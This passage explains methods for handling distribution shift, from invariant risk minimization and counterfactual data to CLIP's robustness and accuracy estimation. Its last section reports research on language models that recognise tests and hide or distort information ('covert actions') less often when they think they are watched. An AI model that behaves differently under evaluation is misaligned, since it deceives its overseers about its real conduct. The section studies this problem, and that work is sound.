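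The penalty is small, however. With the usual logarithmic loss, the colour model has a total loss of about 0.85 and a penalty of $0.015\lambda$, while a model that uses only shape has a loss of 1.12 and no penalty. The shape model has the lower sum of loss and penalty only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
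| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The method recovered most of the accuracy a developer could have achieved by removing the colour, without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. But the developer still has to choose $\lambda$, usually by comparing accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, and this favours the wrong model, one that uses colour. On those images, a model that uses colour is right about 85% of the time and a model that uses shape at most 75%.

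*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measures how much the results depend on which images are used to choose settings. It averages results over the three environments, using each in turn as the target, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With settings chosen on images from the target, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The method's advantage therefore depended on target labels, which a developer doesn't have when the domain is unseen.

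They also tried choosing settings by leaving out one training environment at a time, which gave 36.3% and 34.2%. There were only two training environments, so leaving one out removed the variation needed to learn that colour is unreliable.

Invariant risk minimization has done worse on other versions of the task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two colours of its own and varied how common each colour was. Invariant risk minimization did no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. This is expected if no colour appeared with both labels in training, because colour was then as stable a predictor of the label across environments as shape. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the version with the penalty also fails in variants of the original task, most clearly when colour is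 the stable feature and shape is not.

### How many environments the method needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved, only for linear models, that a relation that is stable across enough training environments is stable across all environments. The number of training environments required grows with the number of inputs, although two were often enough in their experiments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed when the method succeeds. In its model, each example has some stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d$ unstable ones, whose averages for each label depend on the environment. All features are normally distributed, and the developer observes a mixture of them, with unlimited data from $E$ environments.

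If the mixture is linear and $E > d$, the method finds the best model that uses only stable features, apart from some degenerate cases. If $E \le d$ and the environments differ enough, its optimum uses unstable features.

Suppose two hospitals record features $A$ and $B$, each with variance 1 and independent of the other, and half the patients at each hospital are sick. At the first hospital, $A$ averages 1 among the sick and −1 among the healthy, while $B$ averages 0 in both groups. At the second, $A$ and $B$ are swapped. Neither feature has the same relation to the disease at both hospitals, but their sum does, averaging 1 among the sick and −1 among the healthy. A model that uses the sum is right for 76% of patients at each of these hospitals, but for 8% at a third hospital where both features average −1 among the sick and 1 among the healthy.

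Invariant risk minimization does not rule out this sum, which lowers the loss and incurs no penalty. Training on the third hospital as well would rule it out, since no combination of $A$ and $B$ has the same useful relation to the disease at all three. Each new environment removes one such coincidence. By this count, two training environments are just enough for the coloured digits, which have a single unstable feature, but photographs would need many more because they can differ in background, lighting, camera and many other ways.

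Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few environments, a model that uses only unstable features can satisfy the condition and have a lower training error than the best stable model.

For non-linear mixtures, one can construct a model that matches the best stable model near the training environments and the ordinary model everywhere else. With 100 unstable features and one choice of the construction's settings, it matches the ordinary model on at most about four in a million training inputs, so the penalty is tiny and no realistic dataset would reveal the problem. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it matches the ordinary model on nearly all inputs. If the unstable features' relation to the label has also reversed there, the model gets almost everything wrong.

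This result proves that a bad model can score nearly perfectly on the method's objective, but not that training would find such a model. Still, invariant risk minimization was meant for environments unlike the training ones, and Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in the non-linear case it does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training. They extend their results to several later methods based on the same idea.

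### Matching representations across environments

Another family of methods trains the representation $\Phi(x)$ to have the same distribution in several environments, such as hospitals, extending the matching that Cai and colleagues tried on satellite images. This is meant to stop a classifier from relying on anything specific to one hospital.

Matching constrains $p(\Phi(x))$, but the distribution that needs to stay stable is $p(y \mid \Phi(x))$. In the toxin example, exposure ($X_1$) varies more in one environment than in the other, so a method that required identical distributions would reject untransformed $X_1$, even though it is the only variable with a stable relation to the illness.

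Rosenfeld and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2019) as evidence that matching may not be enough even for a target whose inputs are available. For example, suppose the source inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 above 0.5, and the target inputs lie evenly between 2 and 3, with label 1 below 2.5. The rule "1 between 0.5 and 2.5" labels every point correctly. But if the representation keeps only the part of each number after the decimal point, source and target match exactly. A classifier that outputs 1 above 0.5 is then perfect on the source and wrong on every target point.

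No classifier that uses this representation can do well on both the source and target domains, because its error rates on the two always add up to 100%. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, matching has reduced $d$ to zero but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and without target labels the developer would see only the drop in $d$.

Matching representations across domains also conflicts with label shift. If 10% of patients are sick at one hospital and 30% at another, any classifier that uses a perfectly matched representation flags the same share of patients as sick at both. Its error rates at the two hospitals must then add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the original inputs were enough to diagnose everyone correctly.

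Some methods instead match the representation across environments separately for each label, so that sick patients look alike everywhere, as do healthy ones. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this could in principle solve the coloured digits task as well as their own method does, because the digit shapes have the same distribution in every environment. This approach would fail if, say, some environments had more sevens than others.

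### Film reviews with the sentiment reversed

People often know which parts of an input should matter, and a developer can use that knowledge without data from several environments. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did this with film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative had learned to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. These associations are real in the data, but the words describe a film's genre, not the reviewer's opinion of it.

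Kaushik and colleagues paid people online 65 cents per review to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 movie reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the score from 3 stars to 8. The genre didn't need to change, so a negative review of a horror film became a positive one of the same film. If "horror" appears in 70 negative and 30 positive reviews, adding the rewritten versions brings both counts to 100, and the word no longer predicts sentiment.

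A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 80% of other original reviews correctly but only 51% of rewritten ones, about chance level. Training on rewritten reviews alone gave 91% accuracy on rewritten reviews and 58% on originals. Training on both gave 84% on originals and 87% on rewritten reviews. The same total number of reviews, all originals, would have given 85% on originals and 54% on rewritten reviews, so including rewritten reviews lowered accuracy on originals by about one point.

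Rewritten reviews are an artificial test, so results on other kinds of text matter more. The table compares accuracy after training on about 3,400 original film reviews with accuracy after training on an equal mix of original and rewritten ones.

| Model | Amazon product reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (linear) | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
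| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Recurrent network | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| Recurrent network with ELMo word features | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of 15 cases, often by a lot. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, gained less than some of the simpler models because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

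They repeated the exercise with pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A network that read only the second sentence was right 69% of the time, about twice the rate for always giving the most common answer. BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs correctly classified 45% of pairs with a rewritten first sentence. Training it on a mixture of original and rewritten pairs raised this to 65%, but lowered accuracy on original pairs from 78% to 74%.

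This method assumes that the editors changed the parts of a review that determine its label and nothing else. Kaushik and colleagues tested part of this assumption by deleting the edited passages from the training reviews. Three of the five models still recognised sentiment with 58% to 60% accuracy, although the remaining text was compatible with either rating. The associations that the edits were meant to break were therefore real. But when two editors revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. BERT could also tell rewritten reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the editors had introduced patterns of their own.

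### Broad comparisons of methods

A method that works on a task designed for it may not help elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 neural networks to compare ordinary training with eight domain generalization methods on seven image datasets. The datasets included the coloured digits, rotated digits, and objects in photographs, drawings and cartoons. They held out each environment in turn as the target, and gave every method the same network designs and the same number of attempts to choose its settings.

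| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training environment at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Data from the target | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and randomly altered training images. Some earlier methods had probably looked good because the baseline was weak.

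*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reran the comparison with default settings. On a collection of art, clip art, product pictures and real images, ordinary training reached 60.6% accuracy, invariant risk minimization 58.0% and the best method 62.5%. The best method's gain of about two points over ordinary training is useful but small compared with the 37.5% of images it still got wrong.

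Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, reached a more hopeful conclusion after training more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. They created three kinds of shift. In the first, a feature such as colour was correlated with the label in training but not in the test. In the second, some values of a feature were rare in training, and in the third they were absent. In many cases, methods improved on ordinary training, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift, and the researchers found no easy way to choose it in advance.

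The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wiles and colleagues found the most consistent gains from pretraining on a large image collection and from altering the training images, either by hand-written rules or with a second network that learned to change features such as an object's colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already fine-tuned a large pretrained network for every method and altered the training images in their natural datasets, so their baseline included those gains.

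Altering images also relies on an assumption. Randomly changing the colours in a photograph helps if colour is irrelevant to the label, but it removes information that a model needs to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Wiles and colleagues explicitly assume that the mix of attributes, such as shape, colour or hospital, may change, but that images with given attributes look the same in every domain. This assumption extends label shift to several labels at once.

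### When a stable model is worth its cost

A stable model leaves out information that is useful when the environment changes little. Suppose colour matches the label for a fraction $q$ of the coloured digits in a new environment. A model that uses colour alone then has accuracy $q$, and the best model that uses shape alone has 75%. The shape model, which is the stable one, is better only if $q$ is below 0.75. In the two training environments $q$ was 0.8 and 0.9, so colour is the better choice if the next environment is expected to resemble them.

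Whether real shifts are usually large enough to justify a causal model is an empirical question. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) addresses it, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) addresses it for limited amounts of data.

Causal features can also be unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues assume stability by considering only environments in which the average label, given all its direct causes, stays the same. A developer has to record all of those causes, because the relation can change if one is missing, such as fluency in English in the income model.

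Few real shifts satisfy assumptions like these exactly, but guarantees that look more general tend to rely on them too. For example, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that a classifier that uses an input's causal factors, $z_c$, is optimal for causal factors that occur in training. The proof uses the same $p(y \mid z_c)$ for the training environment and the new one. It therefore relies on covariate shift and overlap, applied to causal factors instead of raw inputs. The developer also needs a way to extract those factors.

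### Testing stability across environments

With labelled data from several environments, a developer can test whether a relation is stable among them. For a small number of recorded variables, a method called invariant causal prediction predicts the label from every subset of the variables and keeps the subsets whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. Twenty variables already have more than a million subsets, and an image has far too many pixels to search this way.

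For a complex model, one can group examples by the model's output and compare each group's share of positive labels across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues did this for the coloured digits. Their model was much closer to stable than the ordinary model, but not perfectly stable, especially at extreme outputs, where there were few examples. Sample size limits any such test. If a model gives 100 patients at each of two hospitals a 70% risk, the observed shares of positive labels could easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance.

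The more direct test is to train on all environments but one and measure accuracy on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this assumes the training environments and the target are random draws from the same population. Under that assumption, the test is informative. For example, if a developer tries a fixed model at ten new hospitals, the chance that it does worse at an eleventh than at all ten is at most 1 in 11.

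The assumptions behind all these methods can be partly tested, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz seem to go slightly too far in calling them untestable. A relation that differs between two observed environments is not stable, and colour fails the test for this reason. But a relation can pass because nothing relevant happened to vary. If colour had matched 85% of labels in both training environments, it would have looked as stable as shape, and $A + B$ passed at two hospitals by coincidence. The choice of environments matters too. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset are useless because nothing differs between them, while splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can make a stable relation look unstable.

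The differences between environments therefore matter more than their number. If ten hospitals all use the same make of scanner, a model that has worked at all ten still hasn't been tested on another make, and the 1 in 11 figure does not apply to a hospital chosen because its scanner is a different make.

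## Large pretrained models and the hope that test results carry over

Every method so far starts from an assumption about what stays the same. Developers of large pretrained models usually don't state one. They train a model on hundreds of millions of images or a large part of the public web, and it often does well on data that earlier models failed on.

Many researchers see large pretrained models as the practical answer to distribution shift. Theorems show that every method fails under some shift, but they don't show that such shifts are common. In fair comparisons, methods designed for unseen domains did almost no better than ordinary training, while larger and more varied datasets helped a lot. If a model has trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches of most things, little that a user shows it will be new, and nobody has to predict which shift is coming. *Distributionally Robust Classification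 on a Data Budget* (2023) describes the early results as showing that a model can be as robust as people, given enough data.

Ebtekar and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this view. They observe that methods with hand-built assumptions have scaled poorly, and that the image models that replaced them are built on fewer and fewer assumptions about images. They also cite preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If so, these systems have a very general preference for accessible explanations, which may be the only assumption needed.

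### Accuracy on the line

The case began with a regularity in image classification. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out source data and on a shifted target, then plotted one against the other. In most cases, the points lay close to a line:

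$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_T) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For example, if $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$, a model with 90% accuracy on the source has 78% on the target, and a model with 95% has 87%.

| Source and target | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, and a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
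| Small images in ten categories (CIFAR-10), and the same categories from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013, and from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, and cameras in other places (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it only a fraction of the training data moved it along the line but not off it. Existing theory had given no reason to expect this. Bounds like Ben-David and colleagues' limit how far target accuracy can fall, but within those limits accuracy could vary freely from model to model.

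Source accuracy still usually overestimates target accuracy, because the line tends to run below the line of equal accuracy. But it ranks the models correctly, so a developer who improves source accuracy can expect target accuracy to improve too.

The most worrying exception Miller and colleagues found is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. The task is to say whether a sample contains a tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Neither averaging each model's results over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Altering the training images reduced it but did not eliminate it.

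Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also weakened the correlation, although adding artificial fog did not. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which the correlation depends on how a shift changes the spread of the data in different directions. The theory accounts for the effect of the noise, but they present it only as a starting point. The census and traffic data of Liu and colleagues are further exceptions, with an $R^2$ as low as 0.04.

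Using the line to predict a model's accuracy assumes that the model is similar to the models used to fit the line, and that the target is similar to the one those models were tested on. The first assumption can fail even when the second holds, since pretrained and newly trained models lay on different lines for the wildlife cameras. To check both assumptions, a developer could label a few hundred target examples and test several existing models on them. The developer could also use those labels to measure their own model's accuracy directly, so the line is mainly useful for models that don't exist yet.

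*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to find the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy without target labels. The method measures how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer on the source and on the target. Where accuracy lies on a line, so does agreement, and the two lines nearly coincide. But agreement can't replace the assumption that accuracy lies on a line, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Two models would agree just as often if every answer they shared on the target were wrong.

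### CLIP and varied training data

Models well above the line are better evidence for the optimists. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. It classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and needs no labelled training set.

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the new collection in the first row of the table. People lose almost nothing. CLIP models lose about 6 points, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Several years of research on robust training methods had produced no comparable improvement on ImageNetV2.

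A smaller drop could simply mean a better model, since better models have higher accuracy everywhere. Researchers therefore measure effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_T(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_S(f)),$$

where $\beta$ gives the target accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models reach at the same source accuracy.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of text during training, the use of text descriptions when classifying, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of text, they recovered the original titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. Both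 models lay roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from text had added no robustness.

They also did the reverse. They trained a network on 15 million varied web images without their captions, then used category names found in the captions as labels. The resulting model had no language component but was about as accurate and robust as one trained in CLIP's way on the same images. The number of images did not explain the robustness either, because earlier studies had found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy without moving a model off its line. That left the variety of the training images as the main cause.

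The experiments are well designed, though they compare rather weak models. The best model trained on the recovered text reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below CLIP's. Fang and colleagues also cite a finding that when a broad model is adapted to a narrow task, its effective robustness falls almost continuously as training on the narrow data goes on.

### What the training data contained

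Varied training data could help a model recognise sketches of dogs in two ways. The model might learn what dogs look like from many kinds of photograph, well enough to recognise a sketch of one. Or its training data, collected from the web, might already include many sketches of dogs.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to determine how much of CLIP's accuracy on new test sets comes from having trained on similar images. They used LAION, a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions, and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but 35% of those with no close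 match.

The researchers then removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million of the about 200 million images left after duplicates within LAION had been removed. They retrained CLIP on the rest, and its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would reach roughly 14% on the sketches. So close copies of the test images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage, which supports the optimists' view.

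But the procedure removed only the closest matches. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed the whole style. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and so on) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found at least 16 million renditions in the collection. The earlier study's version, with the closest matches removed, still contained about 12 million.

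They then trained CLIP only on 57 million images that the classifier confidently identified as photographs. This model did markedly worse on renditions than CLIP models trained on the full mixture. The filter was imperfect, and perhaps a million of those images were not clear photographs, but any leftover renditions would have helped the model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

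"Illusion" seems slightly too strong. People using a model trained on the web don't mind whether it recognises a sketch because it generalised or because it had trained on other sketches. The two studies together suggest that the training data must include both the style and the object, but need not include that object in that style. This is an improvement over a model that needs examples of every combination.

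It is also an overlap assumption, though a weaker one than importance weighting needs. As with the cartoon cats, the labels are stable, and the varied data supply the missing inputs. A developer can check the assumption before use by searching the training data for the style and the objects in the target, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. This requires access to the training data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP. Without access, a developer can only test the model on labelled examples.

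More varied data help much less when $p(y \mid x)$ changes. In the invented diagnostic test, half of flagged patients are sick at the source hospital, and 79% are sick at a hospital with an outbreak. A model trained on equal numbers of flagged patients from both would learn that about 65% are sick, which is wrong for each hospital. It could do better if the records included each patient's hospital or how common the disease was at the time. The extra variety would then help because somebody had recorded the missing variable, but the training data would still not cover a third hospital with a bad batch of reagent.

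Images with obvious labels are therefore a favourable case for this approach. A tumour in the tissue images is harder to recognise than a dog, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the results at a new hospital predictable.

### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

If varied data make models robust to most shifts but not all, the next best thing would be a way to tell which shifts a given model can handle. Garg and colleagues propose a simple method, Average Thresholded Confidence, that needs only labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

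1. Run the finished model on source examples that it did not train on. Record its error rate and its confidence in each answer.
2. Find the threshold $t$ for which the share of source examples with confidence below $t$ equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the target examples. The share with confidence below $t$ is the estimated target error.

For example, if the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 source images, the threshold is the confidence level that 100 of those 1,000 images fall below. If 250 of 1,000 target images fall below the same threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 75%. Confidence can be the probability the model gives to its chosen label, or the negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few labels.

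Average Thresholded Confidence assumes that the number of target examples above the confidence threshold set on the source still matches the number the model gets right. It doesn't require a calibrated model. It would be simpler to estimate accuracy by averaging the model's confidence on the target, but neural networks are often overconfident, and more so on unfamiliar data.

Garg and colleagues report that their estimates are two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the best result in each row from four earlier methods, after the researchers recalibrated the models on source data.

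| Target | Average Thresholded Confidence | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Living things, same subtypes | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 18.3 | 29.3 |

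The method did best in every row, but its improvement ranged from sevenfold to almost none. In the last two rows, the training data contained only some subtypes of each category and the target contained others, as if a model had learned "dog" from terriers and was then tested on poodles. An estimate that is wrong by 11 or 18 points on average would be little use to a hospital.

Garg and colleagues tested whether learning from earlier shifts could correct such errors in a rival method. They fitted a line between the method's estimates and the true accuracy, using labelled data from shifts that involved familiar subtypes, and then applied the line to the new subtypes of living things. This reduced the method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but Average Thresholded Confidence had an average error of 10.2 points without any such correction. The relationship between estimated and true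 accuracy had changed with the kind of shift.

An artificial case that Garg and colleagues analyse, with details invented here, helps explain why the method works when it does. A classifier scores chest X-rays by taking the cloudiness of the lungs and adding 3 if the picture came from a portable scanner, or subtracting 3 if it came from a fixed one. It diagnoses pneumonia if the score is positive, and its confidence grows with the score's distance from zero. Cloudiness is spread evenly from 1 to 9 for sick patients and from −9 to −1 for healthy ones.

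When sick patients have portable scans and healthy ones have fixed scans, the classifier is always right, and the score is at least 4 away from zero. When the scanner is misleading, a sick patient's score lies evenly between −2 and 6, so the classifier is wrong a quarter of the time. (Healthy patients are the mirror image.)

If scans are misleading for 10% of source patients, the error is 2.5%. The threshold is then a distance of 1 from zero, because a quarter of the misleading cases lie between −1 and 1, and no other cases come that close. If scans are misleading for half of the target patients, the true error is 12.5%, and the same percentage of patients fall below the threshold. The estimate is right for any share of misleading scans.

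However, half of the cases below the threshold are correct answers, and an equal number of wrong answers, with scores between −2 and −1, lie above it. The method therefore does not identify which answers are wrong, and its estimate is right because these two groups cancel. In general, Average Thresholded Confidence assumes that, at the source's threshold, the target has as many confident mistakes as unconfident correct answers.

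Suppose the target patients have milder signs, with cloudiness between 1 and 3 for the sick and between −3 and −1 for the healthy. Every misleading scan now leads to a wrong answer, but only half of the misleading scans fall below the threshold. If half of all scans are misleading, the true error is 50% and the estimate is 25%. Garg and colleagues give this kind of narrowing as a case where the method overestimates accuracy. They acknowledge that, because of their impossibility result, the method must fail on some shifts.

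A developer can check the assumption by labelling a small random sample of the target data. If a sample of 200 contains 30 confident mistakes and 12 unconfident correct answers, the difference of 18 is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard deviation would be about 6.5. The same labels would also measure accuracy directly, to within about seven points, so the check is most useful to someone who expects a steady supply of new unlabelled data and wants to know whether to trust the estimator for the next few months.

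### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets where the model with the highest source accuracy is the wrong choice, although accuracy on the line suggests that a developer can always choose it. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or source and target.) In these datasets, reaching the highest target accuracy meant losing some source accuracy.

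Teney and colleagues point out that many studies would miss this pattern because they select models by source accuracy. With the coloured digits, that rule would discard every model that relied on shape.

Mistakes in the training labels can produce the same reversal. A model can fit a wrong label only by using some irrelevant detail of the example, such as a smudge in the corner of an X-ray. This need not reduce accuracy much on the source, where such details stay within their usual range. In a target where they vary more, the fitted details can outweigh the real signal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on the target error of linear classifiers under such conditions. They show that noisy labels and irrelevant features together can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated.

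Most of the standard test collections show a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift, which optimists can cite as evidence that reversals are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this correlation reflects the collections more than the models. In a version of the coloured digits where colour matched the label for 85% of the test images, about as often as in training, models that use colour would do best on both training and test data, and accuracy would lie on a line. But the test would not measure what happens when colour becomes misleading.

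Salaudeen and colleagues identify the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on an unstable feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most leading test collections don't meet them. This also weakens the conclusions of the broad comparisons of training methods, because a test where unstable features still work can't show the benefit of avoiding them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends building tests around events that disrupt old associations, such as a pandemic.

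This argument doesn't fully answer the optimists, because if harmful reversals were rare in data collected from many real places, they may be rare in use too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines that possibility using OODSelect, a method that searches the target data for a subset where models with higher source accuracy are less accurate on it. It found such subsets in widely used test collections, and they sometimes made up more than half of the target data.

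Average accuracy across all patients can easily hide a group for which the ranking of two models reverses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 target patients have ordinary X-rays and 100 have an unusual condition. One model is right for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, and another is right for 90% and 70%. The first model is better overall, with 91.5% against 88%, but worse for patients with the unusual condition. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), reports a real case in which chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions (those of the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

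A search over many possible subsets will find some that show a reversal by chance, so finding them is weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that the subsets were large and their members had something recognisable in common. A developer can avoid the search by naming the important groups in advance and checking whether accuracy lies on a line within each.

The disagreement has become fairly narrow. Few researchers on either side doubt that varied data help or that some shifts remain harmful. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen, who led both of these studies, objects to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. The evidence supports his objection. It also supports the optimists' view that a broadly trained model is usually a better starting point than a narrow model with a special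 training method.

### Language models that recognise tests

Language models have the broadest training data of any model type. Developers increasingly use them as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Before release, developers test how often a model lies, cheats or exceeds its permissions. They then assume that it will behave the same way in use.

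The assumption is that the probability of each behaviour, given the situation, is the same in tests and in use. This is a form of the covariate shift assumption, with the model's behaviour in place of the label. If the tests contain too many situations of one type, reweighting can correct for it.

An X-ray gives an ordinary classifier no sign of whether it is part of a test or a doctor is waiting for the answer. Tests of language models often do contain such signs, because somebody made up the situations. For example, the company is fictional, there are unusually few files, and an opportunity to misbehave is unusually easy to find. A model trained on a lot of text about AI testing may detect these signs, and its behaviour can then depend on them.

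Whether a situation is a test then plays the same role as the date in the grue example, because it has one value throughout the source and another throughout the target. "The model behaves well" and "the model behaves well in situations that look like tests" fit the results equally well, and reweighting can't separate them because the source and target don't overlap. A model could follow the second rule without any plan to deceive, since it may have learned in training that contrived situations call for caution.

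The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 4.9%, which is close enough to 5%. If it recognises 20%, the measured rate falls to 4%, and if it recognises 90%, to 0.5%.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which measured this effect. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model hides or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against such actions before acting, then tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from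 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This appears to be a large improvement that carried over to new situations, but part of it may have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and in one experimental training run, recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers therefore altered the reasoning to make the models more or less aware of being in a test. Covert actions became rarer when awareness went up and more common when it went down. The researchers could not determine exactly how much of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

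Developers have since reported similar findings. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that a situation was artificial, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research saw so many remarks about testing in early versions of the model that it did not expect its tests to provide much evidence about the model's alignment without a lot of further work. The government-backed International AI Safety Report, published the same month, also says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

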